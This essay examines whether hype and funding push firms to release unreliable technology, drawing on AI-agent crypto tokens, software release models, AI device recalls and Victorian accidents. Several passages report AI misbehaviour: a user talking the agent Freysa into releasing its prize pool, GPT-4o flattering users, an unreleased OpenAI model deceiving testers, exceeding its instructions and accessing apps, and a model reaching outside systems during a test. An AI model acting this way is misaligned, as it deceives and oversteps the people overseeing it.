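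Token buyers valued the agents far above the assets in their treasuries. The tokens of ai16z, the best-known agent, reached a total value of $2.7 billion in January 2025, while its treasury never held more than $23 million. Another agent, Axelrod, reached a total token value of $22.7 million, with a treasury that peaked at $2,244. The token prices mostly peaked within a few weeks of one another, and the treasuries usually peaked later. That timing suggests that buyers were following a shared story about AI agents and paying little attention to how each agent performed.

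The tokens then fell by an average of 93 percent from their highs. Yu and colleagues traced 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens of eleven projects and calculated a combined loss of $191.7 million by February 2026. About 62 percent of the wallets lost money. The top 1 percent of the profitable wallets took 81 percent of the gains.

The average loss was about $200 per wallet, but the median was less than $30 for every project and only a few cents for some. One person can own many wallets, and the method counts any tokens that arrive in a wallet as a purchase, even if the owner moved them from elsewhere. The whole crypto market was also volatile. Solana, the currency of the blockchain that most of these agents used, was at one point 54 percent below its peak. All three researchers had ties to crypto companies, which makes their criticism somewhat more credible but may also explain why they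 call the results signs of an immature market.

Bad trading by the agents caused little of the loss. The eleven treasuries combined were still up $34.3 million when token holders were down $191.7 million. Most holders lost money because they had paid too much for a token, as happens in a bubble. "Premature deployment" better describes an agent that loses its users' money through its own mistakes, and the treasury results are not strong evidence that this happened.

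*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) summarises a survey of 306 agent-token projects, which found that internet jokes or market mood drove 44 percent of them and that only 13 percent were for trading and analysis. Many buyers may have known they were gambling on a joke, in which case the agent's trading ability hardly mattered to them.

Some agents did lose money directly. In November 2024 a user persuaded an agent called Freysa to hand over a prize pool of $47,000, an incident listed in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025). The loss was limited to the prize, and people expected someone to try for it. A bank would have been reckless to give the same agent control of customers' savings.

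A more lasting concern is that crypto wallets, which hold the keys for sending digital money, can let AI agents pay without asking a person to approve each transaction. That may remove a safeguard, and crypto payments are usually hard to reverse. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) disputes developers' claims that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the wallet makes the agent no more intelligent, and whoever runs its servers can still shut it down.

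According to SVB, such wallets were moving from prototypes to pilot programmes at the start of 2026. Larger companies have since joined in. PYMNTS reports that Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, launched a platform on which agents can hold assets and pay each other with little or no human involvement. Visa has developed a system that lets agents pay by card, so companies can automate payments without crypto.

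### Capital or habits?

Crypto is too small to have financed much of the AI boom. Huxiu puts worldwide venture funding at $510 billion in the first half of 2026, of which crypto companies received $10.8 billion, about 2 percent. The new funds at a16z, Paradigm, Framework and Haun Ventures, another crypto firm that has widened its scope, total $4.8 billion. Even if all of that had gone into AI, it would have been only 2 percent of what AI companies raised in the first quarter of 2026. CoreWeave grew much larger than any of these funds, but with money from outside crypto, including $2 billion that Nvidia paid for its shares.

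Crypto may have influenced AI more through its habits than its money. Those habits included launching early, promoting products before much of them existed, and relying on users to find the faults. A few people can spread habits like these, so crypto could have had this influence even though the sums of money were small.

There is good evidence of the first two habits among the agent tokens. Anyone could launch an agent on an open platform and immediately start selling its token, and Yu and colleagues conclude that this let naive or speculative agents appear before there were proper standards. The evidence that developers relied on users to find faults is thinner. Freysa was a public challenge with a fixed prize, so it was closer to a sensible small trial than to a careless release.

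But these were mostly crypto projects with AI added. They show that crypto developers kept their habits when they took up AI, but not that other AI companies learned those habits from them. Software companies were releasing unfinished "beta" versions long before Bitcoin, and the AI industry was overselling agents in the 1990s. Venture capital could also have encouraged the same behaviour in both industries without either copying the other.

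Some habits may also be spreading the other way, from ordinary startups to crypto. Bloomberg's *Crypto Crashes Rattle Venture Capitalists After $19 Billion Haul* (2026) describes crypto investors under pressure to adopt the usual startup discipline of finding a product people want, earning money from it and keeping customers. Investors who have just lost money on hype might be more cautious about the next boom.

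The idea that AI companies learned from crypto to release products too early is therefore still conjecture. Researchers could test it by adapting Townsend's method. They would compare AI companies that took money from crypto investors, or hired crypto founders, with similar companies that did neither, before and after the connection began. For each company, they would measure the faults it knew about when it released its products.

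## Why would a well-funded firm release an unreliable product?

A company may launch a product too early, even if it hasn't learned bad habits from crypto, because it calculates that waiting would cost more than dealing with the faults later. Funding alone doesn't change that, because a company that can hire more testers still can't stop a rival from launching first.

Each week a firm holds back a product, it can lose customers and funding. Software engineers have a standard model for weighing this cost of delay against the cost of releasing software with faults.

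### When to stop testing

In the late 1970s, Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto modelled how testing uncovers faults, the mistakes in a program that can make it fail. They then asked when a company should release the program, in *Optimum release time for software systems based on reliability and cost criteria* (Okumoto and Goel, 1980).

Testers find faults quickly at first, while there are many to find, and more slowly as the program improves. The model assumes that they find faults at a rate proportional to the number still hidden. The expected number found by week *t* is then

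m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

where *a* is the expected number of faults at the start and *b* is the rate at which testers find each one. If *b* is 0.1 per week, they find roughly a tenth of the remaining faults every week.

Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, set out the costs. Fixing a fault costs c1 during testing and a larger amount, c2, after release. Each week of testing costs c3, which can include a cost of delay. If the company releases the program after *T* weeks, and customers eventually run into every remaining fault, the total cost is

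C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·(a − m(T)) + c3·T

One more week of testing costs c3. It also saves c2 − c1 on each fault that testers find that week, because the company fixes that fault before release instead of afterwards. By week *T* the testers are finding a·b·e^(−bT) faults a week, so the company should stop when

a·b·e^(−bT) = c3/(c2 − c1)

The right-hand side is the number of faults that testers must find each week to justify the cost of continuing. If they would find fewer than that even at the start, the cheapest choice is to release the program untested.

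Suppose a program has 100 faults and a *b* of 0.1 per week. If c1 is $1,000, c2 is $11,000 and c3 is $20,000, testing is worth continuing only while it finds at least two faults a week. Testers find ten a week at first, and the rate falls to two after 16.1 weeks, when 20 faults remain. The table compares this case with a boom in which each week of delay costs an extra $60,000, and with a case in which users bear $5,000 of the $11,000 that each released fault costs.

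| Situation | c3 | c2 | Faults per week needed to justify testing | Weeks of testing | Faults left at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boom, firm pays for all harm | 20 | 11 | 2 | 16.1 | 20 |
| Boom adds a cost of delay | 80 | 11 | 8 | 2.2 | 80 |
| Users bear part of the harm | 20 | 6 | 4 | 9.2 | 40 |
| Both | 80 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 100 |

In the boom, the company releases the program with four times as many faults, even though the program is no worse to begin with and the testers are no slower. By the company's own accounts, even skipping all testing would cost it only about $22,000 more than the best plan, out of a total of about $1.1 million.

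When users bear part of the harm, the company saves about $39,000 by testing for 9.2 weeks instead of 16.1, and users lose another $100,000. Liability law could move some of that loss back to the company.

The program may still be unreliable on the release date that costs the least. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) gives the chance of running for some period without a failure as e^(−k), where *k* is the expected number of failures in that period. If customers use the program as heavily as the testers did, its chance of running for the first week without a failure is about 15 percent with 20 faults remaining and about 1 in 2,000 with 80.

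Rearranging the stopping rule gives the number of faults left at release, c3/(b(c2 − c1)), which does not depend on the starting number, *a*. A company whose product starts with 200 faults would test for 23 weeks and still release it with 20 of them, so a long testing period is not in itself a sign of a better product.

The formula doesn't include the company's wealth either. Funding helps if the company spends it on testing. Suppose twice as many testers cost 40 a week and find each fault twice as fast. During the boom, the company would then test for 3.5 weeks and release the product with 50 faults instead of 80. But funding can also raise the cost of delay if the company's next round depends on a launch.

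The company's calculation is the same wherever the 60 a week comes from, but the effect on everyone else is not. If a delay would leave customers without something useful, they lose from it too, and may prefer a faulty product now. If they would buy an equally good product from a rival during the delay, the rival would gain what the company lost, and an early release gives the public nothing in return for the extra faults.

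### Where AI breaks the assumptions

*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists Goel and Okumoto's assumptions: the expected number of faults is finite, testers find each fault at the same constant rate, and programmers repair it instantly and perfectly. The cost formula also treats every fault as equally expensive.

Perfect repair is the hardest of these to believe for AI. In an ordinary program, a programmer can usually find the faulty code and correct it. A language model's mistakes come from billions of numbers set during training, and engineers can rarely tell which ones are responsible. They can retrain the model or put a filter around it, but the mistake may come back when a user words the request differently. Retraining may also cause new mistakes, so the number of faults can go up as well as down.

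The constant rate is also doubtful. Testers find the failures they look for, but miss some that appear when millions of users ask for things no tester thought of. If some failures are common and others require a rare combination of circumstances, testers find the common ones first. The number of failures found each week then falls, and the company may conclude that it is nearly finished when the remaining failures are just harder to find.

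The assumption that every fault costs the same matters most for agents. An agent that deletes a live database can stop a business, while a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours annoys someone. A company that estimates its average cost per fault from ordinary complaints can miss a rare failure that costs more than all of them combined. The company also can't pay out more than it owns, so its share of a very large loss is limited.

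Some differences favour an early release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, which limits the harm from faults noticed quickly. AI can also help with the testing, which would raise *b*. The worked example is therefore better evidence of which way each cost pushes a company than of how many weeks an AI company should test.

### Selling first and fixing later

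Software companies can fix a program after selling it by sending out a patch. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) analyzes how this affects release dates. Writing a patch costs about as much for a thousand customers as for a million, whereas a car maker has to repair each car. A software company with a large market can therefore afford to release a buggy program early and fix it later. In the paper's 2006 version, a software monopolist releases its product with more bugs than a monopolist with comparable costs that sells physical goods, and spends more on support afterwards.

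Their main result is that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Users benefit from getting a useful program sooner, but the monopolist presumably can't charge them for all of that benefit, so it has too little reason to hurry.

Competition makes a firm release its product sooner. When Arora and colleagues added a second firm to their model, the firm with the more valuable product entered the market earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and invested more in patching. Customers can still be better off in the model because they get the product sooner and with better support, so an early, buggy release does not prove that a company treated its customers badly.

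There is some evidence that competition affects vendors' behavior in practice. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared security flaws shared by different numbers of vendors and found that competition affected how long the vendors took to issue a patch. This finding is about what vendors do after release, so it offers little evidence about whether competition made them release too soon.

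Most AI assistants run on the vendor's computers, so the vendor bears more of the cost when something goes wrong. The worked example implies that such a vendor should test for longer. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a vendor that runs the software itself does best by releasing it earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them. The vendor also makes a larger profit. Both results can be right, because moving software to the vendor's computers changes more than who pays for defects. But a vendor that bears more of the cost of failure won't necessarily be more cautious.

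Patching works best when failures do little damage and can be reversed. A patch cannot recover a payment that an AI agent has already sent to a thief. Retraining a model is also less dependable than correcting a line of code, so an AI company that plans to fix its product later is relying on repairs that may not work.

### The belief in getting big fast

During the dot-com boom, many investors believed that an internet company had to grow quickly or lose its market for good. The slogan was "Get Big Fast". *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) found very little direct evidence for this strategy at the time investors adopted it. The strategy drew on academic theories about products that become more useful as more people use them. Those theories apply to some businesses but not to most online shops.

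They explain its spread with a model in which each venture capitalist has some private information about a startup and can also see what other venture capitalists have funded, though not why. If the first two back large, fast-growing companies, a third whose own information favours starting small may reasonably decide that two opinions outweigh one, and back a large company too. The fourth then sees three large investments and does the same. Soon nobody's decision reflects what they privately know. Results take years, so the mistake can last a long time. Pension funds and other backers can't tell the two strategies apart, so they stop funding both when the large companies fail.

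Goldfarb and colleagues followed internet startups that had sent proposals to one venture capital firm between 1998 and 2002. About half survived for five years, a rate at least as high as in other young industries. Startups that had raised money from venture capitalists or other private investors were no more likely to survive than those that hadn't, and the amount they raised made no difference. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the boom may have produced too few internet companies, because people with good ideas for small companies saw no point in starting them.

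They measured survival, which can't show whether the companies that grew fastest had the least reliable products. But the belief would raise a company's estimate of the cost of delay, and companies act on that estimate. Suppose managers in the worked example believe that each week of delay costs 60 when it costs nothing. They release the product with 80 faults after 2.2 weeks and end up about $323,000 worse off than if they had kept testing. Even careful managers would do this if they believed what their investors believe.

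More money also changes which companies get funded. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, studied 12,285 American startups that raised their first money between 1985 and 2004. Startups first funded in a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile), when many others were also raising money, had a 35 percent chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20 percent for those first funded in a fairly quiet one (the 25th).

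Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors back riskier companies during a boom, with more failures and bigger successes. If investors were only funding worse companies, the ones that succeeded should also have done worse. But among the startups that went public, those funded in the busier quarter were worth about $54 million more on the day of the offering. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

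A new technology might attract money and be risky at the same time, without the money causing the risk. To isolate the effect of the money, the researchers looked at increases in venture funding that followed successful fundraising by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and universities often treat buyout and venture funds as one kind of investment, so money flows into both regardless of what startups have to offer at the time. The link between funding and risk was stronger for these increases. It also held when the researchers compared investments by the same venture firm, so bad bets by new investors can't explain all of it.

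Bankruptcy is a poor measure of whether a product was ready, because a startup can fail with a sound product that nobody wants, and an unreliable product can sell well. The successful startups funded in busy quarters took almost as long to go public as those funded in quiet ones, which doesn't suggest a great rush, though a stock market listing isn't a product launch. The study does support an earlier step in the argument, that boom money goes to companies with less certain prospects. Some of them will have unproven technology, but whether they test it properly is a separate decision.

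### Racing to be first

When companies race to release a product, the cost of delay depends on what their rivals do, rather than being fixed as it is in the worked example. Each company that hurries gives the others a reason to hurry too.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

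A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so losing is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Start with the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all the teams choose the same *s* and one of them lowers it by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s·e* to the team. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that event it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

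s = μ/(en)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity brings the five-team figure down to 60 percent and the two-team figure down to zero.

The risk rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero when no team knows any team's capability, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when every team knows every team's. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. AI companies publish test scores for their models, so they know a good deal about where their rivals stand.

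There are exceptions. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams can be safer if they all know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, while a company that loses a product launch can launch again next month. That makes ordinary competition much less dangerous than the race they model. But in their model, a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else, and the teams still cut their precautions. A company whose customers bear some of the harm has less reason to be careful than those teams do.

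Science offers a better test than business, because outsiders can measure the quality of the work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database. Each structure in the database is scored on how well it fits the experimental data, and the score doesn't depend on how interesting the protein is. Teams that lose the race to be first receive 21 percent fewer citations, according to *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), also by Hill and Stein.

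"Race to the Bottom," Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's study of structural biology, uses what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how often others would cite its structure. It then compares projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising projects were 4 percentage points (60 percent) more likely to be part of a race. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure down to about the bottom quarter.

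Hill and Stein found that quality declined less on promising proteins among publicly funded groups whose mission is to cover many kinds of protein and who care less about publishing first. If the only reason for the decline were that important proteins are harder to work on, it should have been just as large in these groups. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who were led to expect strong competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

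This is good evidence that racing lowers quality, with two reservations about applying it to AI. Scientists race for credit, and they have no customers who can test a protein structure and ask for a refund. The damage was also largely temporary, because later teams usually produced a better structure. Each of these required a new experiment, at about $120,000, and selling first and fixing later is much less attractive when the fix costs as much as doing the job again. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion.

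### Recalls of AI medical devices

Evidence from AI products themselves is harder to find, since most companies don't publish their products' faults. Medical devices are an exception, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public record of recalls. The FDA clears nearly all AI devices through a route that doesn't require a new trial on people.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Most of the 182 recalls concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement.

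Publicly traded companies made 53.2 percent of the devices but had 91.8 percent of the recalls. A few devices with many recalls each could exaggerate that difference, so the researchers also estimated the odds that a device was recalled at all. After adjusting for clinical testing, year of clearance and medical specialty, they found that the odds were 5.9 times as high for public companies (95 percent confidence interval, 2.4 to 14.6). If private companies recalled 2 percent of their devices, for example, that ratio would mean about 11 percent for public companies.

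Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pushing public companies to launch faster, and call for more research. They didn't measure investor pressure or how long each company tested its device, and several other explanations are possible.

The simplest explanation is that public companies probably sell far more of each device, since they accounted for 98.7 percent of the recalled units. A fault that appears once in 100,000 scans will soon turn up if thousands of hospitals use the machine, but may never turn up if only ten do. Large companies also tend to have staff who collect complaints and report problems, while a small company might not notice the same fault.

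The products may also differ. A large manufacturer can sell a scanner with AI built in, which has more parts that can break than a startup's program for reading the images. Some of the recalls were for physical or biochemical hazards, which may have had nothing to do with the AI. Adjusting for medical specialty would account for only part of this difference in products.

Treating private companies as free from investor pressure is also a problem, because many are startups that depend on venture capital. If investors' impatience causes recalls, these startups should have many recalls too. A fairer test would count recalls per unit sold and check whether companies launched products just before an earnings report or a funding round.

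The finding about clinical testing bears more directly on premature deployment. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.7. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), a later study, followed 903 devices, and its results are less clear. Makers recalled 43 of the devices, after a median of 458 days. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to face a recall as those with published studies. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference or with a large one.

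The two studies used different measures and found different numbers of recalls, so their ratios aren't directly comparable. Both suggest more recalls among devices with less evidence behind them, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Ren and colleagues' main results concern clinical evidence and reported problems, and neither support nor contradict the claim about public companies.

### What AI laboratories have done

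The companies that build the largest AI models have a great deal of money, but competition with close rivals may still lead them to rush releases. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Staff and outside testers said they had less time and fewer resources, and blamed the pressure to keep ahead of competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

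OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier, so it wasn't short of money. It replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts could be true. In the worked example, automation raises *b*, and a company that finds faults faster can stop testing sooner without releasing more of them. But automated tests won't help with a danger that takes people two months to think of.

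Later that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI said some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the formal tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, so the company released it, a decision it later called wrong.

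Here managers did overrule testers, though the testers' warning was vague. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that investors or a rival's launch forced the decision. The company's measurements were misleading because people enjoy flattery and tend to favor it in a short trial. OpenAI had no specific check for flattery before release, even though researchers had been measuring it in language models for years. Ordinary testing could have found the failure. The quick withdrawal limited the harm but did not undo the effects of any bad advice that users had already followed.

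In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what testers had asked it to do without checking with them. The company's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

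OpenAI had a lot to lose by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. An agent that deceives its users is most dangerous on those tasks, so releasing it would also have been very risky.

OpenAI may have lost less by delaying than it seems. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation, so customers already had something new to buy. By holding back GPT-6.1, it lost only the new model's advantage over those already on sale. A startup with a single product and a few months of cash would have had much more to lose. Being well funded and having other products may therefore make it easier for a firm to wait, the opposite of what we would expect if more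 money simply led to more haste.

In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the changes. The incident shows that a model can cause trouble before any customer has it, so delaying its release doesn't remove the risk.

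OpenAI has since said it will push for compatible international standards for deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Such standards would address the problem Armstrong and colleagues describe, because a company loses less by waiting when its rivals have to wait too, although the standards would also suit a company that is already ahead.

These cases all come from one laboratory, so they don't show how often laboratories rush. Journalists can examine a released product, but they usually don't hear about a cancelled one. OpenAI confirmed the Astra decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Other companies may have held back models without the public knowing, or released models over objections that never leaked.

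## What failed during the railway and dot-com booms?

AI companies seldom explain publicly why they released or withheld a product. Victorian railway accidents are better documented because government inspectors investigated them and published their findings. Railways and the internet also turned out to be very useful, so worthless technology doesn't explain the failures.

A failure can come from haste, when a company skips checks it could have made, or from novelty, when nobody yet knows enough to prevent it. Both booms had some failures of each kind. But the deadliest British railway accident of the nineteenth century happened four decades after the boom ended, when the company had known of a remedy for 11 years.

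### The Railway Mania

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830 and soon proved that trains could carry passengers and freight between cities. In the mid-1840s interest rates fell, railway shares rose, and investors rushed to fund new lines, buying shares with a 10 percent deposit. Parliament had to approve each route, but it did not properly check whether the line could cover its costs, and many members had invested heavily in railways.

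In 1846, the peak year of Britain's Railway Mania, Parliament passed 263 Acts setting up new railway companies. Their planned routes totalled 9,500 miles, nearly the length of Britain's entire network today. Then share prices collapsed. Many middle-class families lost their savings, and about a third of the authorised lines never opened. George Hudson, one of the most powerful railway promoters, turned out to have been paying dividends out of investors' capital.

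All of this hurt investors. The best-known accident of those years is a good place to start asking whether the boom also made trains more dangerous.

### The Dee Bridge

When a load bends a beam, it squeezes the top and stretches the bottom. Cast iron withstands squeezing well but is brittle when stretched, and engineers in the 1840s knew this. Robert Stephenson, a leading railway engineer, nevertheless used cast-iron girders for a bridge over the River Dee at Chester. Each girder was made of three large castings joined end to end. He ran bars of wrought iron, which is much less brittle, along the girders to strengthen them.

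Stephenson anchored the bars to the girder itself, so when it sagged, they moved with it instead of resisting the bending, and could not relieve it.

The builders finished the bridge in September 1846, and it opened to local trains after the government's railway inspector approved it. Stephenson later had the oak beams under the track covered with stones to protect them from fire, because a bridge on another railway had recently burned and collapsed. The stones added weight. On 24 May 1847 a girder broke under a passenger train and the carriages fell into the river. Five people died and nine were seriously injured.

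Captain Simmons, the army engineer who led the inquiry, drove a locomotive over the remaining girders and found that they sagged by several inches. The broken girder had cracked first in the middle. He concluded that repeated bending had weakened it and that the wrought-iron bars had not reinforced it at all. Stephenson maintained that the train had left the rails and struck the girder, but witnesses had seen the girder break first, and the locomotive reached the far side still on the track. In 1849 a Royal Commission condemned the design.

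The bridge opened prematurely, since ordinary testing could have exposed the weakness beforehand. Simmons needed only a locomotive and a way to measure the sag. Novelty also played a part, because engineers knew little about how repeated bending weakens metal, and the bridge had carried trains for months without breaking.

The connection to the boom is weaker. Simmons blamed the design rather than a rushed schedule, and both an eminent engineer and a government inspector had thought the bridge was sound, which suggests overconfidence more than haste. Building thousands of miles of railway at once may have left experienced engineers with less time for each bridge, but the inquiry's findings don't establish that.

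Cast-iron bridges kept failing long after the boom. One collapsed at Bullbridge in Derbyshire in 1860, and another near Leek Wootton in 1861, killing a train's driver and fireman. Both bridges had plain girders without Stephenson's bars, and such girders often broke because of hidden flaws in the metal. After another bridge broke at Norwood Junction in 1891, a review of all similar bridges finally recommended replacing them.

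### Armagh and the law of 1889

For many years, government inspectors urged railway companies to adopt three safety measures:

- Interlocking, which connects signals to points (the movable rails that switch trains between tracks) so that staff can't set them in conflict.
- Block signalling, which keeps a train out of a section of track until the train ahead has left it.
- Continuous brakes, which let the driver brake every carriage at once. The automatic kind also comes on by itself if the train breaks apart.

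The inspectors worked for the Board of Trade, a government department with no legal power to order any of this. In 1880 one of them complained that the Board had told every company more than 20 years earlier that passenger trains needed more brake power. Most of the large companies had resisted.

The Great Northern Railway of Ireland received a more specific warning in 1878. After one of its trains came apart and the two parts collided, an inspector, General Hutchinson, told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented the collision. The company replied that its existing brake was only an experiment, but kept it for another 11 years.

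The engine applied that brake by drawing air out of a pipe running along the train to create a vacuum. If anyone disconnected the pipe, air rushed in and released the brakes. In an automatic vacuum brake, the vacuum holds the brakes off instead, so disconnecting the pipe stops the carriages.

On 12 June 1889 a train carrying about 940 people on a Sunday school outing stalled on a steep hill outside Armagh. The railway official in charge decided to take the front part on to the next station and come back for the rest. Uncoupling the last ten vehicles released their vacuum brakes, so only a handbrake and some stones under the wheels held them. The front part rolled back slightly as it tried to start, bumped the rear part and sent it running down the hill.

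The line had no block signalling, so staff at Armagh had waited 20 minutes and then sent the next train, which was climbing towards the runaway carriages. The collision killed 80 people and injured 260.

Hutchinson investigated this accident too. He put most of the blame on the official, who had broken company rules and could have waited for the next train to push the first one over the hill. Tests showed that the handbrake alone could have held the carriages if someone had applied it properly. But he also found that an automatic brake, which the train lacked, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster.

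The Regulation of Railways Act became law on 30 August, 79 days after the accident. It let the Board of Trade require all three measures on passenger railways. Once the companies complied, serious accidents caused by inadequate brakes stopped in Britain.

Some railway companies fitted automatic brakes before the law required them. By 1889 about 60 percent of passenger vehicles in England had them, but in all of Ireland only one engine and six vehicles did. Their wide use in England shows that the brakes were practical, so the Irish company chose to delay fitting them.

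Hype explains little of that delay. The Mania was long over, and the company was putting off an expense, not racing to launch something. And the railways of the 1840s couldn't have fitted automatic brakes, because inventors hadn't developed them yet.

During the debate on the bill, the MP John Brunner argued that passengers would be safer if Parliament left the choice of equipment to the people who understood it best. He had a point, because an early law might have required continuous brakes of any kind, including the kind that failed at Armagh. But by 1889, inspectors had known for over a decade which kind worked.

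### Exploding boilers

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, has used the similar history of steam boilers as a warning about software. In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1994), she observed that computers had caused few accidents until then because engineers had been slow to put them in control of dangerous equipment. That restraint was disappearing as the economic benefits became clearer.

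According to Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, engineers in the early nineteenth century quickly learned how steam behaved in an engine's cylinder but understood little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it. The safety devices they added didn't work well because nobody knew exactly why boilers exploded. Accident rates fell rapidly only after engineers had worked out how boilers generate steam, well after the middle of the century.

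Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes ordinary carelessness with boilers. Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked at more than 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. After 1800, engineers began to use pressures above 30. Some users put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure further. A factory inspector doubted that one engine operator in ten understood the pressure he was working at, and knew of a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four floors of workers.

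Recorded deaths from boiler explosions in Britain rose from 209 in the 1840s to 710 in the 1860s. Part of the increase came from better records and part from the growing number of engines. But Bartrip calculates that between about 1840 and 1869, deaths rose faster than the total horsepower of stationary steam engines.

The authorities were also slow to learn from the explosions. Coroners' juries usually had no engineering knowledge, often heard witnesses who had none either, and returned verdicts of accidental death. Coroners couldn't count on getting money to hire an engineer. The Home Office and the Board of Trade each insisted that boilers were the other's responsibility. Parliament didn't pass a Boiler Explosions Act until 1882, and Bartrip notes that Britain never introduced regular government inspection of boilers on land.

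Leveson's comparison is limited because boilers explode for a few physical reasons, which scientists had to discover only once, while a new program can fail in ways no earlier program did. If anything, this difference suggests that knowledge about software safety will take longer to catch up.

On American steamboats, however, explosions became rarer relative to the distance people travelled before there was any effective regulation. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compares explosions on western rivers with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. There were four explosions in 1825 and ten in 1851, but people travelled about 36 times as far in 1851. Single years can mislead, but the average rate of explosions per mile travelled by passengers and crew also fell by about 80 percent between 1825–29 and 1847–51.

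The improvement came largely from many small changes by boilermakers and crews, including a change to the water pump. Crews kept their fires burning at the dock to avoid losing time raising steam again at every stop. But the engine drove the pump, so when the boat stopped, the water level could drop and expose hot metal, which weakened. Most explosions happened at or near docks, and this haste contributed to them. A separate pump, known as the "doctor", solved the problem and came into wide use shortly before 1852.

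Regulation helped only when it was strict. An 1838 law required inspections but set no standards for them, and the inspectors' only income was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they inspected. Langlois and colleagues found that this law had no measurable effect. A second law, in 1852, required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. In 1853 the explosion rate was 77 percent below what the earlier trend would have predicted. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to 42 percent because the predicted rate had kept falling. The new pump may also have helped reduce explosions.

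The delays between recommendation and law were long:

| Measure | Recommended | Effective law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler inspection on British passenger steamships | 1817 | 1851 | 34 years |
| More brake power on British passenger trains | Before 1860 | 1889 | At least 29 years |
| Better gauges and iron for American steamboat boilers | 1836 | 1852 | 16 years |
| Automatic brakes on the Great Northern Railway of Ireland | 1878 | 1889 | 11 years |

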